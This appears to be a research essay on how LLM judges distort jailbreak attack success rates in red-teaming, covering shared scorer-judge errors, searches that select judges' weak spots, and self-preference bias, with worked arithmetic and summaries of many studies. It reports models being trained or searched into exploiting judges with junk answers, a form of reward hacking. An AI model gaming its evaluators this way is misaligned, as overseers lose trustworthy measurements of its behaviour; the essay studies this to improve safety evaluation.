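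Leniency therefore causes a different problem in each setting. Some survey respondents are more lenient than others and give higher marks on both measures. This creates covariance, the tendency of two sets of scores to rise and fall together. A red team with one judge has no such differences between raters. If that judge is equally lenient towards every reply, the success rate may be much too high, but the leniency creates no covariance between the search scores and the final verdicts.

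The kind of covariance found in survey research also appears when a study compares several models, each of which grades its own attacks. Suppose three attackers each truly succeed 20% of the time and, as judges, all three models catch 90% of real successes. If their false positive rates are 5%, 15% and 25%, the reported success rates will be 22%, 30% and 38%. The third model looks like the best attacker only because it is the most lenient judge. Its search scores would probably be high as well, so across the three models, high search scores would go with high final success rates. A reader could mistake this for evidence that the search scores predict real success. If any one of the three models judged all the attacks, the reported rates would be equal, provided that the judge's error rates didn't depend on the attacker.

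When one model is both attacker and judge, its errors produce covariance between the two sets of scores only if they vary from reply to reply in the same way in both roles. Suppose the bank's assistant gives four replies, two written as fiction and two in plain language, and a correct grader would score all four at 0.4 for compliance. A model that is always lenient by 0.2 scores each reply at 0.6 in both roles. The average is too high, but the scores don't vary, so they can't correlate.

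Suppose another model adds 0.3 to the fictional replies and subtracts 0.3 from the plain ones. Its scores are 0.7, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.1, and the average is still 0.4. If it grades this way both times, its two sets of scores correlate perfectly, although the replies don't differ in compliance. This is common method variance in the strict sense. In the closest survey designs, each person answers the same questions many times. The 2024 article explains that subtracting each person's average from their answers removes stable habits such as general leniency, but not the effects of mood or of the questions themselves. Likewise, subtracting a model's average leniency would not remove the difference in how it treats fictional and plain replies.

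Some of the causes of bias identified in survey research apply less well to models than to people. A person may adjust a second answer to match a remembered first one, but a model that grades a reply in a fresh session has no record of its earlier score. It may still give the same score, because the same model is reading the same text. Leaving time between two questionnaires lets a person's memory of the first one fade, but waiting should do little to make a model's second verdict more independent, because an unchanged model would have the same tendencies a month later.

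Implicit theories are a closer fit. A model that treats fictional framing as harmless, or a detailed reply as a compliant one, can do so as attacker, search scorer and final judge. The finding about vague questions probably applies here too. A model with no written definition of success has to supply its own, as happened in some of the papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed. Shared context corresponds to shared instructions, such as a grading rubric that two different models apply.

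What counts as a mistake depends on the purpose of the test. Campbell and Fiske point out that a response habit one researcher wants to remove may be the trait another wants to measure. If a team only wants to know how often a particular model would accept the target's replies, it can use that model's verdicts without correction. The same verdicts are biased if the team presents them as a measure of how often the target breaks a company's usage policy.

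The survey estimates of how much a shared source inflates correlations don't apply to red-teaming success rates. An increase of 60% to 96% in a correlation between two ratings of employees is no reason to reduce a success rate by a similar amount. A true success rate of 80% couldn't rise by 60%, since it would pass 100%. The sceptics' argument about random error doesn't apply either, because random error weakens correlations, whereas a judge's random mistakes can raise or lower a success rate.

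Errors that vary from reply to reply can distort the success rate even when the average score is right. With a cutoff of 0.5, none of the bank assistant's four replies actually succeeds, but the model that overrates fiction counts two as successes. If the same model had also scored replies during the search, it would have kept the fictional replies, dropped the plain ones, and then judged every remaining reply a success.

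## Searching and grading by the same standard of compliance

An automated search keeps the replies that its scorer marks as compliant, including failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. A final judge with the same standard of compliance is likely to make the same mistakes, so selection alone can inflate the attack success rate.

The search discards most of the failures that the scorer grades correctly, so the final judge receives only a mixture of real successes and failures that the scorer misgraded as successes. Against a strong target, where real successes are rare, the misgraded failures may make up most of this mixture. A judge with different weaknesses would reject most of them.

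### Twenty failed replies

Suppose an attacker makes 20 attempts at one goal and all of them fail. If the scorer has a false positive rate of 0.05 and its errors are independent, the chance that it grades all 20 replies correctly is 0.95^20, or about 36%. So there is about a 64% chance that it accepts a failed attempt as a success, at which point the search stops and passes that reply to the final judge.

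If the final judge also has a false positive rate of 0.05, but its errors are independent of the scorer's, the chance of reporting a false success is 0.64 × 0.05, or about 3%. The chance rises to 51% if the judge repeats 80% of the scorer's errors, and to 64% if it always gives the same verdict as the scorer.

These judges would look identical in an ordinary accuracy check, because each wrongly accepts 5% of randomly chosen failed replies. They differ only on replies that the scorer has already accepted, so a team has to test the judge on those replies to measure the overlap.

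An independent judge can also make the measured success rate too low. Suppose the twentieth attempt would have been a real success. There is a 62% chance that the scorer wrongly accepts one of the first 19 replies and ends the search before that attempt. The independent judge will probably reject the accepted reply, and the team will count the goal as a failure although one more attempt might have achieved it. A judge with the scorer's standard would report a success, which would be wrong about the reply but correct that the goal was achievable. If the success rate falls when a team brings in an independent judge, part of the fall may therefore come from real successes that the search stopped too early to find.

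### How a search finds a judge's weak spots

The example treats all failed replies alike, but a real scorer misjudges some kinds more often than others. Suppose it wrongly accepts 20% of failed replies written as fiction and 2% of those written in plain language. If one failed reply in six is fiction, the overall false positive rate is 5%, as before. If the attacker uses fictional framing so often that half of the failed replies are fiction, the rate is 11%, and the chance of at least one false success in 20 failed attempts rises from 64% to 90%.

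The attacker draws out more of the replies that the scorer misjudges, though the scorer is no more lenient than before. An attacker built on the scorer's own model might do this more than most, but an attacker from another developer with the same tendency to use fiction would raise the scorer's error rate just as much.

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested a similar prediction on mathematics problems. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with a language-model judge as the only source of reward. These judges sometimes accept junk, such as a lone curly bracket or the words "Thought process:", as a correct answer. For each of 14 kinds of junk, they measured how often the model produced it before training and how often the judge accepted it. They call the product of the two rates "exposure".

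The model learned to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. The kind of junk it exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest false positive rate in only six. In five of those runs, it had neither the highest false positive rate nor the highest starting frequency. A search therefore doesn't always find the judge's worst weakness, because it also has to come across that weakness often enough.

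Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where a junk answer was often the only one in its batch to earn a reward. The nearest equivalent in red teaming is a strong target, against which the attacker has few real successes to learn from. Lyu and colleagues also note that the two rates can rise together, for instance when a judge accepts a format that the model already tends to use. Using one model as both attacker and judge could cause this.

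However, the evidence is indirect. The team had to plant the junk in the model's training data because it almost never appeared naturally, and the runs without planted junk showed no exploitation. The model also wrote the answers that the judge graded, whereas an attacker in a red-teaming test can influence the replies only through the target.

*Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026) shows that a simple search can have the same effect without any training. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote code solutions in batches of eight, and the two best solutions were the starting point for the next batch. Half of each solution's score came from tests visible to the search, and half from Claude Opus 4.8 as judge. Hidden tests then checked whether the code worked.

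One task was to merge overlapping ranges of numbers. In one run, 90 of 96 solutions got high scores but failed the hidden tests, and in another, 93 of 96 did. These solutions merged ranges that didn't touch. In one case that Gozel quotes, Opus 4.8 found the faulty line, correctly described what it did, and gave that behavior as a reason for a perfect score.

When Gozel had Opus 4.8 solve the task, it succeeded in one attempt out of three, and its answers contained versions of the same misconception. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model from the same family, succeeded in all three attempts. With Haiku as the judge, only 4 of 96 solutions got a high score but failed the hidden tests. Belonging to the same model family therefore mattered less than whether the judge had this misconception.

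Gozel also tried making the judge write its own solution first and accept only code that matched it. This removed every false pass on the ranges task, where the solution Opus 4.8 wrote was correct. On another task its solution was wrong, and false passes rose from 37 and 41 in the two runs to 50 and 75. The study had only four tasks, and the scores differed from the hidden test results on just those two.

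### Is a scorer trained the same way independent?

An obvious precaution is to use one model to score attempts during the search and another to grade the results. *HarmBench* (2024), which introduced a widely used set of harmful requests, forbids attackers to optimise directly against its final classifier and provides a separate classifier for the search. The search classifier has a different base model and was trained on half of the final classifier's training examples.

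On about 600 replies with human labels, the search classifier made 51 errors and the final classifier made 41, with 26 in common. *HarmBench* presents this as evidence that the two are distinct enough. That seems too optimistic, because the final classifier repeated about half of the search classifier's errors, whereas independent classifiers would have shared only three or four. If false positives overlap as much as errors in general, the chance of a false success in the 20-reply example would be 33%, much better than 64% but far from 3%. (The paper also gives the search classifier's agreement with the human labels as 88.6%, which would mean about 68 errors rather than 51, so the overlap is approximate.)

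Chouldechova and colleagues tested how much a separate scorer changes the success rate. They repeated a study by Huang and colleagues that generated many replies to each harmful request, used a scorer to pick the best one and had a judge grade it. They generated 49 replies to each of 100 requests under a range of settings. In one version the judge both picked and graded the reply, and in the other a separate scorer picked the reply before the judge graded it. The separate scorer led to "only a modest reduction" in the success rate. The paper plots both sets of results but doesn't give a number for the drop.

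A modest drop could mean the problem is small. Perhaps most requests that counted as successes had at least one truly harmful reply among the 49, and any decent scorer would have picked it. But the scorer could also have picked failures that the judge then counted as successes. These explanations can't be told apart because nobody labelled the replies by hand. The experiment does rule out the extreme case in which all the successes are false and the two models' errors are independent, since the success rate would have collapsed.

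The scorer was also very similar to the judge. Both were classifiers built on BERT, an early language model, and Huang and colleagues trained them in the same way on different examples from the same distribution. The result therefore shows the effect of selecting with a near-copy of the judge, and a less similar scorer might have lowered the rate further.

An older experiment gives some idea of how much it matters how closely two models are related. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, studied reward models, which predict how highly people would rate an answer. They pretrained five versions of a model that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuned each version five times. For each task and model size, this produced 25 reward models with almost the same accuracy. One reward model picked the best of up to 64 answers, and the team compared its rating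 of that answer with the other reward models' ratings.

The scorer that had picked the answer rated it highest. Scorers fine-tuned from the same pretrained version rated it lower, and those from other versions rated it much lower. This can happen without any preference for familiar writing, because the highest of many imperfect scores tends to be too high, and scorers with similar errors will overrate the same answer. This evidence suggests that a second scorer fine-tuned from the same pretrained version will still share many of the first one's errors. Even scorers with different pretraining shared some errors, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that averaging their scores didn't eliminate the problem. The scorers were small, with at most three billion parameters.

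*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measures how often judges are wrong about the same items when choosing the better of two answers, using reference labels to identify errors. Two Qwen judges that differed only in their training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models, so changing the seed is a poor way to get an independent judgment.

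Using a judge from a different developer may not help much. The errors of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had an average correlation of 0.56 on general questions and 0.60 on safety questions. The correlation between the errors of leading models and those of small open models was only 0.07 on the general questions. Hossain and colleagues don't identify the cause. Some of the high correlation could come from mistakes in the reference labels, since accurate judges would all be marked wrong on the mislabeled items.

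Evidence is mixed on whether judges from the same model family make more similar errors than judges from different families. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 judge configurations to check product data for online shops, found error correlations of 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them. Hossain and colleagues found a similar gap on one dataset, but on another the correlation was slightly lower within families than between them.

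We can apply these correlations to the 20-reply example. If the scorer and judge have the same false positive rate, f, and their errors on failed replies have correlation r, the judge repeats a fraction f + r(1 − f) of the scorer's false positives. The table uses f = 0.05.

| Relationship between scorer and final judge | Error correlation | Scorer's errors repeated | Chance of a false success |
|---|---|---|---|
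| Independent | 0 | 5% | 3% |
| Different models | 0.24 | 28% | 18% |
| Same model, different training seed | 0.37 | 40% | 26% |
| Leading models from three developers, safety questions | 0.60 | 62% | 40% |
| Invented example | 0.79 | 80% | 51% |
| Identical verdicts | 1 | 100% | 64% |

The middle rows are only a rough guide, because the correlations come from choosing between two answers, not grading compliance. Still, they suggest that it is unrealistic to assume any two language models make fully independent errors, and that the gain from replacing the final judge depends heavily on what replaces it.

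### An audit with human labels

The best evidence from human labels on searches that use a judge's feedback comes from *A Coin Flip for Safety*, which Leo Schwinn's group at the Technical University of Munich and its collaborators released in March 2026. The team ran five attacks on four open models, using 100 requests from HarmBench, and collected 6,642 human labels. They labelled 2,370 replies themselves, and a labelling company did the rest.

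They grouped the attacks by how each one uses a judge. One attack uses the judge's score directly to improve its prompts. Another generates up to 10,000 replies to a request and selects the one a judge rates most likely to be harmful, which gives the judge many chances to make a mistake. They classed the other three as independent of judge feedback.

The team corrected the success rates by multiplying each one by the judge's precision for that attack. In the case they highlight, the attack that generates thousands of replies had the highest success rate before the correction and the lowest afterwards, as one would expect if the search were collecting the judge's mistakes. The corrected rates are probably too low, though, because the correction removes false successes without adding back the real ones that the judge missed. For single verdicts, the error formula implies that the measured success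 rate multiplied by precision equals the true success probability multiplied by the judge's true positive rate.

One attack appears in two versions, with and without the judge's score in its optimisation. A judge called JailJudge was tested on how well it separated harmful replies from harmless ones in Llama-3.1-8B's output, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.64 on the version without judge feedback and 0.48 on the version with it. Feedback may have steered the attack towards replies that are hard to judge, but this result covers only one judge and one target.

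Other results fit the selection route less well. Human ratings of harm stayed roughly flat as the attacks progressed, which is consistent with a search that finds the judges' mistakes rather than real harm. But if the search were getting better at finding those mistakes, the judges' scores should have risen too, and they didn't rise consistently. The grouping of the attacks is also doubtful, because it puts PAIR, in which one model keeps refining a prompt, among the methods that don't use judge feedback, although the paper itself describes PAIR as refining prompts using feedback from a safety judge.

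A larger limitation is that people labelled only replies that an automated judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. This saved a lot of work, but it removed the obvious refusals that any judge would classify correctly. Suppose a test produces 900 clear refusals and 100 flagged replies, and a judge correctly classifies all of the refusals and 55 of the flagged replies. Its accuracy is 55% on the flagged replies but 95.5% overall. The "coin flip" in the paper's title therefore describes accuracy on flagged replies. Because people didn't label the unflagged replies, the audit also can't show how many successful attacks StrongREJECT missed.

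The low accuracy still matters because a search also passes on only the replies its scorer flagged. The 55% in this example is the more relevant figure for a judge that grades the output of such a search.

The paper reports that the sample had 1,437 harmful replies (78%) and 5,205 harmless ones (22%). The percentages appear to be swapped, since 1,437 of 6,642 is 22%. If so, people judged nearly four-fifths of the replies that StrongREJECT had flagged to be harmless. This share doesn't estimate StrongREJECT's general precision, because the attacks contributed very different numbers of replies.

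*Defense-as-Skill* sampled equal numbers of attacks that its judges had labeled successes and failures, and found much higher agreement with people, at 94% for one judge and 98% for another. Every error was a false success, so about 12% and 4% of the judges' "success" verdicts in the samples were wrong. The sampling explains part of the difference from the Schwinn group's results. The task was also easier to judge, because an attack on an AI agent counted as successful only if it had a specified, observable effect.

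The Schwinn group also tested whether agreement among judges indicates that they are right. On several kinds of request, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. Judges with an overall accuracy of 51% to 59% were right about only 17% to 30% of the replies that all the other judges had misclassified, so they repeated the others' mistakes 70% to 83% of the time. The 80% in the 20-reply example is therefore plausible for difficult replies, although a judge is more likely to repeat a mistake that several others have made than one made by a single scorer.

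*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found a milder version of the same problem in tests of whether one sentence follows from another. Nine judges from seven model families provided about as much information as two independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. If a search scorer and a final judge agree about a reply, the second verdict adds less evidence than it seems to, even when the models come from different companies.

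### A search scored by its own attacker

The selection route predicts that outside judges should reject many of the successes found by an attacker that scores its own search. Figures in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) seem to contradict this. The study, from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence (AI4I), tested three Anthropic models. A scorer flagged apparent successes, and a panel of five judges from five vendors reviewed them. A flagged case counted as confirmed if at least four judges agreed.

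In the one campaign where the attacker scored its own search, the panel confirmed 93.8% of flagged cases. In the other campaigns, which used a separate scorer, it confirmed between 15.5% and 71.8%. The self-scored campaign had the highest confirmation rate by 22 percentage points, but its rate should have been among the lowest if self-scoring had filled the results with false successes.

This counts against the idea that self-scoring always inflates the results, but the campaigns also differed in other important ways. The campaign with the 71.8% rate had the same target, Claude Fable 5.1, but used a different attack method. Campaigns that used the same method with the separate scorer had confirmation rates of 54.4% and 59.9%, but they had different targets and an older attacker. Because a scorer's precision depends on the target, the change of target alone could explain some of the gap.

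The separate scorer was Qwen3.7 Max, and both attackers were modified Qwen models, so the study has no campaign with a scorer from another model family. It compares an attacker that scores itself with an attacker scored by another Qwen model. If Qwen3.7 Max shared the attackers' standard of compliance, both arrangements could have the same bias.

One of the five panel judges, Qwen3.8 Max, was also from the attackers' family. It confirmed 66.0% of all flagged cases, close to GPT-6 Astra Pro's 66.5%, so there is no obvious sign that it was unusually lenient toward attacks from its own family. The strictest judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, confirmed 20.0%. Because the rule required four votes out of five, a case that Gemini rejected could pass only if all four other judges, including Qwen3.8 Max, confirmed it.

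The panel reviewed only the cases that a scorer had flagged, so it could find false successes but not missed ones. Franco acknowledges this and treats the reported success rates as lower bounds. The same gap limits what the 93.8% confirmation rate can show about the attacker as a scorer. A scorer that flags only the most blatant successes will have nearly all of them confirmed, however many others it misses, so the rate can't show whether the attacker judged its own search accurately or just strictly.

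## Whether models recognise and prefer their own text

Besides shared mistakes, a judge's preference for its own model's writing could cause shared-model bias. Most research on this preference has models grade text they wrote. A red-teaming judge does this only when the same model is also the target. The effect is probably weaker when the judge grades another model's reply to a prompt its own model wrote, so these studies give a rough upper limit on it.

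### The first experiments

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, asked whether models favour their own text because they recognise it. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarised 1,000 news articles from each of two collections, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail, which also contain summaries written by people. Each model saw two summaries of the same article, one of them its own. The team asked it which summary was better, to measure self-preference, and which one it had written, to measure self-recognition. Both scores are the probability that the model gave to its own summary, averaged over the two orders of presentation. When the summaries swapped places, GPT-4 reversed its preference in 25% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 58% and Llama 2 in 89%.

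All three models recognised their own summaries more often than chance, GPT-4 with 73.5% accuracy, and tended to prefer them. The team had no human ratings of quality, but two models can't both be right if each prefers its own summaries to the other's. Suppose GPT-4 scores its own summaries 0.7 against GPT-3.5's, and GPT-3.5 scores its own 0.6 against GPT-4's. These scores add up to 1.3, but they would add up to 1 if the models agreed about quality. The actual sums were above 1 for every pair of models, so at least one model in each pair was biased.

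The models were much worse at recognising their own summaries when they were shown one summary at a time, as a red-teaming judge is usually shown one reply. Only GPT-4 could then tell authors apart with any real accuracy, and it rarely labelled a summary as its own, even when it had written it.

The team then fine-tuned the models (trained them further on a small set of examples) to change how well they recognised their own text. Training on summaries of 500 articles was enough to raise the self-recognition accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 above 90%. Across the fine-tuned versions, self-preference rose linearly with self-recognition. Versions trained on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, fit the same line.

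Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that this correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes preference. The fine-tuning taught models to pick their own summary out of a pair, and the preference test used the same format, so the training could have raised both scores directly. The fine-tuning also made the models more confident in their choices. The team ruled out the possibility that the fine-tuned models recognised their summaries because the summaries had improved, because judges slightly preferred the original models' summaries.

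In another test, the team labelled each summary with its author and then swapped the labels. On XSUM, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary was labelled as their own. The swap made no clear difference on CNN/DailyMail or for Llama 2. The XSUM result shows only that some models favour text labelled as their own, and a judge usually gets no such label.

### The familiarity explanation

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose that judges prefer familiar text, whoever wrote it. They measure familiarity by perplexity, which is how hard a text is for a model to predict. A model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) given the tokens before it. For a text of N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N,

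perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N)

Perplexity is 2 if every token has a probability of 0.5, and 10 if every token has a probability of 0.1. Models generate text by selecting tokens to which they assign high probability, so a model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model.

Wataoka and colleagues used conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two models. For pairs that include the judge's own answer, they define

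bias = P(judge agrees with people, when people prefer the judge's answer) − P(judge agrees with people, when people prefer the other answer)

When people preferred GPT-4's answer, GPT-4 agreed with them on 94.5% of pairs. When they preferred the other answer, it agreed on 42.5%. The difference between these rates gives GPT-4 a bias score of 0.520, the highest of eight models. Three models had slightly negative scores. GPT-4's score may overstate its favouritism, because people preferred its answer in 1,960 of 2,238 pairs. When such a strong model loses, the two answers may often be close in quality, and any judge would make more mistakes on close pairs.

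To test the familiarity explanation, the team grouped pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two answers. Most of the six judges tested chose the more familiar answer more often, and four did so more strongly than people did. At similar levels of perplexity, four of the six treated their own text and other models' text about the same. This suggests that authorship adds little beyond familiarity. However, the team couldn't get perplexity values for GPT-4, so they couldn't test the judge with the largest bias.

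If the familiarity explanation is right, a red-teaming judge could favour its own model's style without recognising the text as its own. A target's reply that repeats the attacker's phrasing might have low perplexity for a judge built on the attacker's model, and removing the attacker's name from the transcript would not change that.

### Separating bias from merit

A strong model that prefers its own answers may simply be right. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, therefore used tasks with checkable answers: mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions and short programs. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of the same seven models. The team calculated two figures from pairs in which exactly one answer was correct:

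legitimate share = cases where the judge picks itself and is right ÷ all cases where it picks itself

harmful rate = cases where the judge picks itself and is wrong ÷ all cases where the other answer is right

On mathematics, 97.3% of the self-preference of Qwen2.5-72B, the largest Qwen model tested, was legitimate. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it chose its own 86% of the time. Both figures can be true because the model was seldom wrong. Suppose its answer is the correct one in 1,000 pairs and the wrong one in 30, and it picks itself in 950 of the first group and 26 of the second. About 97% of its votes for itself are then correct, even though it picks itself in about 87% of the pairs where its answer is wrong.

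Stronger models had higher harmful rates, especially in mathematics and multiple choice. Chen and colleagues treat this as overconfidence that could undermine using models to supervise other models. But the harmful rate doesn't measure how often the judge would have chosen a different model's wrong answer, so it can't separate overconfidence from poor judgment.

For tasks without a single correct answer, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human ratings to control for quality. Nine models answered 596 prompts, and three people rated each answer on qualities such as completeness and helpfulness. The same nine models then acted as judges. Slightly simplified, the team's statistical model is

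judge's score = judge's baseline + β × human score + γ (if the answer is the judge's own) + λ (if it comes from a relative) + error

Here β measures how closely the judge follows the human ratings, γ measures its preference for its own answers, and λ measures its preference for answers from other models in the same family. In the team's invented example, the baseline is 0, β is 0.8 and γ is 0.25. An answer with a human score of 0.5 gets 0.65 from the model that wrote it and 0.40 from an unrelated judge with the same baseline and β.

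The real effects were far smaller. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers by roughly 0.02, when most average scores fell between 0.90 and 1. The gap between those two models was about the same size, so this bias could change which one ranks higher. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families, while Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down.

These estimates depend on the human ratings, and agreement among the raters, corrected for chance, averaged only 0.28, where 1 is perfect. If the ratings are noisy, the statistical model doesn't fully adjust for quality, and some of a good model's merit can show up as self-preference. The main results did hold when Spiliopoulou and colleagues replaced the human ratings with ratings by other models. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) uses a panel of three outside models as its standard of quality.

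### Replacing the judge's answer with another model's

Even when the better answer is known, self-preference is hard to tell from error. A model that can't solve a question often can't recognise a good solution either, so it will sometimes choose its own bad answer by mistake. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that earlier studies counted many such mistakes as self-preference.

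They define bias as the average probability that a judge votes for its own answer, minus the share of questions on which its answer really is better. They then split the judge's votes for itself into two kinds. Earned self-preference is its average probability of choosing its own answer when that answer is better. Unearned self-preference is the same probability when its answer is worse. If "accuracy" is the share of questions on which the judge's answer is better, then

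bias = (1 − accuracy) × unearned − accuracy × (1 − earned)

Suppose a judge's answers are better on 60% of questions, its earned rate is 0.9 and its unearned rate is 0.5. Undeserved credit is then 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 and missed merit is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, so the bias is 0.20 − 0.06 = 0.14. A judge that flipped a coin would also have an unearned rate of 0.5, so that rate alone is not evidence of favouritism.

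Their control measures what the judge does when its own answer isn't there. They take a question on which the judge's answer was worse than a reference model's answer. They then find a third model whose answer to that question was also worse than the reference, put it in place of the judge's answer and ask the judge to choose again. The difference is

excess = P(judge chooses its own inferior answer) − P(judge chooses the third model's inferior answer)

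If the question merely confuses the judge, it should make about as many mistakes either way, so the average excess should be near zero. When several models qualify as the third model, the team averages over them. A statistical test then checks whether the excess is reliably above zero.

Roytburg and colleagues applied this control to four earlier designs. Three came from Panickssery and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, and *Beyond the Surface*, and the fourth tested whether paraphrasing answers to hide their author reduces the bias. The tests covered 37,448 comparisons across 9 datasets and 16 models. The table shows some of the results, and its third column is calculated from the other two figures.

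| Judge and task | Chooses its own inferior answer | Chooses another model's inferior answer | Excess (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 32.9% | 37.6% | −4.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, programming | 15.3% | 14.8% | 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, mathematics | 54.1% | 34.1% | 20.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, multiple choice | 65.4% | 42.1% | 23.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B, following instructions | 43.5% | 20.6% | 22.9 |
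| GPT-4, XSUM summaries | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 |

Llama-3.1-8B chose its own wrong answers to mathematics problems about a third of the time, but it chose other models' wrong answers slightly more often, so these errors do not indicate self-preference. Qwen2.5-72B also often misjudged other models' answers, but its error rate was 20 percentage points higher for its own answers.

#### What the headline figures mean

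*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* gives conflicting accounts of its two main figures. According to the abstract, 51% of examples remain statistically significant and cover 89.6% of total self-preference, which would mean that most of the bias survived the control. According to the introduction, evaluator uncertainty accounts for an average of 89.6% of measured self-preference, so most of the bias disappeared. The lay summary on the conference's website has a third version, in which 89.6% of reported instances show no sign of true self-preference.

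The detailed results, which include 54 combinations of a judge and a dataset, support the introduction. Across the 50 combinations that don't involve news summaries, the control reduced unearned self-preference by an average of 89.6%. This is consistent with the conclusion, which puts the part above the control at 10.4%. The 51% appears to refer to combinations rather than examples, because 28 of the 54 (52%) had a significant excess. In 21 of the 54, the excess was zero or negative.

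The 89.6% average is also slightly high, because a negative excess counts as a reduction of more than 100% and offsets cases in which much of the bias remained. Capping each reduction at 100% lowers the average across the same 50 combinations to about 85%. With either average, most of what earlier designs measured as unearned self-preference also appeared when the judge's own answer was absent.

#### What remains after the control

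The remainder is concentrated in larger models. Qwen2.5-72B had a significant excess on all three tasks with checkable answers, and Llama-3.3-70B on two of them. The smaller Llama-3.2-3B had no significant excess on any. But strong models make few mistakes, so there is little data on the judges that matter most. The mathematics result for Qwen2.5-72B is based on only 20 wrong answers, compared with 144 for Llama-3.2-3B.

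The original finding from news summaries held up least well. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 both chose other models' inferior summaries more often than their own. This is not strong evidence of a bias against their own text, because the replacements for GPT-4's summaries came from newer models such as DeepSeek-V3. Both summaries had lost to the same reference, but one may have lost by much more than the other.

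Roytburg and colleagues checked this weakness in several ways. Judges that beat the reference model more often tended to have replacements that did too (correlation 0.85). Excluding replacements from the judge's own family barely changed the results. If judges strongly favoured models from their own family, those replacements would have hidden some of the bias, and excluding them should have increased the excess.

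The remaining excess may not come from authorship. A model that makes a mistake when solving a problem may accept the same mistake when judging, as Opus 4.8 did in Gozel's experiment with overlapping ranges. It may also reject a different mistake by another model. To control for this, the team repeated the tests using only replacements that had reached the same wrong answer as the judge. The average excess for Qwen2.5-72B fell from 12.8 to 7.9 percentage points, which suggests that shared mistakes explain part of it. For Llama-3.3-70B it rose from 4.4 to 13.5. When the team instead used the two models closest to the judge in ability, the excess was 7.9 points for Qwen2.5-72B and 2.1 for Llama-3.3-70B. The estimate is therefore fairly stable for Qwen2.5-72B but not for Llama-3.3-70B.

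The team's argument from uncertainty is less convincing. They found that judges were about as uncertain when choosing between two answers they hadn't written as when one was their own, and took this as further evidence against favouritism. But their measure of uncertainty, entropy, is the same for a 70% chance of choosing an answer as for a 30% chance. A judge's chance of choosing an answer could rise from 30% to 70% when that answer was its own, and its entropy wouldn't change.

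### Yes-or-no verdicts from newer judges

In all of these experiments except the one by Spiliopoulou and colleagues, judges mainly chose between two answers. But a red-teaming judge usually decides whether a single reply meets a criterion. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested this format with 12 judges, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They compared each judge's false positive rate on its own failed answers with its average rate on failed answers from unrelated models.

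They used three sets of tasks. In the first, a program could check whether an answer followed an instruction such as "no commas". In the second, it could check whether code passed a test. The third set was medical conversations with more subjective criteria, for which the majority verdict of five judges served as the reference.

| Judge | Instructions: own / unrelated | Code: own / unrelated | Medical: own / unrelated |
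|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21.9% / 14.9% | 38.0% / 1.9% | 8.3% / 5.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 35.9% / 36.6% | 29.7% / 16.6% | 3.1% / 3.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 80.0% / 61.7% | 6.3% / 7.6% | 10.2% / 9.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.1% / 70.6% | 77.8% / 57.9% | 17.0% / 24.1% |

No judge in the table favoured itself by a similar amount on all three tasks. GPT-5 had the highest ratios, but its result for instructions comes from only 32 failures and isn't statistically significant. Llama 4 Maverick was lenient towards its own code and strict towards its own medical answers. A correction based on one task could therefore make the results worse on another.

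The effect on a reported rate also depends on how many percentage points the judge's false positive rate rises. A rise from 5.4% to 8.3% adds at most 2.9 points to the share of answers the judge passes. A rise from 1.9% to 38.0% would add up to 36 points and could make the result useless.

GPT-5's code result needs some caution because the few tests it fails may be unusually hard to judge. So Pombal and colleagues looked only at tests that both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failed. GPT-5 was still about 5.5 times as likely to wrongly pass its own code as Claude's. It was also about 12 times as likely to wrongly pass code by GPT-oss-120B, an open model from the same developer, as code by unrelated models.

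This makes difficulty alone an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out shared mistakes. Two programs can fail the same test for different reasons. If GPT-5 misinterpreted the task when writing its code, it may repeat that error when judging, and a related model may make the same error.

On the medical task, GPT-5 gave itself a relative bonus of 4.6 points out of 100. Self-preference was slightly stronger for criteria that described a fault in the answer, the closest equivalent to asking whether a reply is harmful. This somewhat supports the concern that a target model judging its own replies would overlook harm and lower the measured attack success rate.

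Pombal and colleagues also found much more self-preference on the instructions task when a model chose between two answers than when it judged one at a time, perhaps because comparing answers makes it easier for the model to recognise its own. Pairwise experiments therefore probably overstate the problem for a typical red-teaming judge, which scores one answer at a time.

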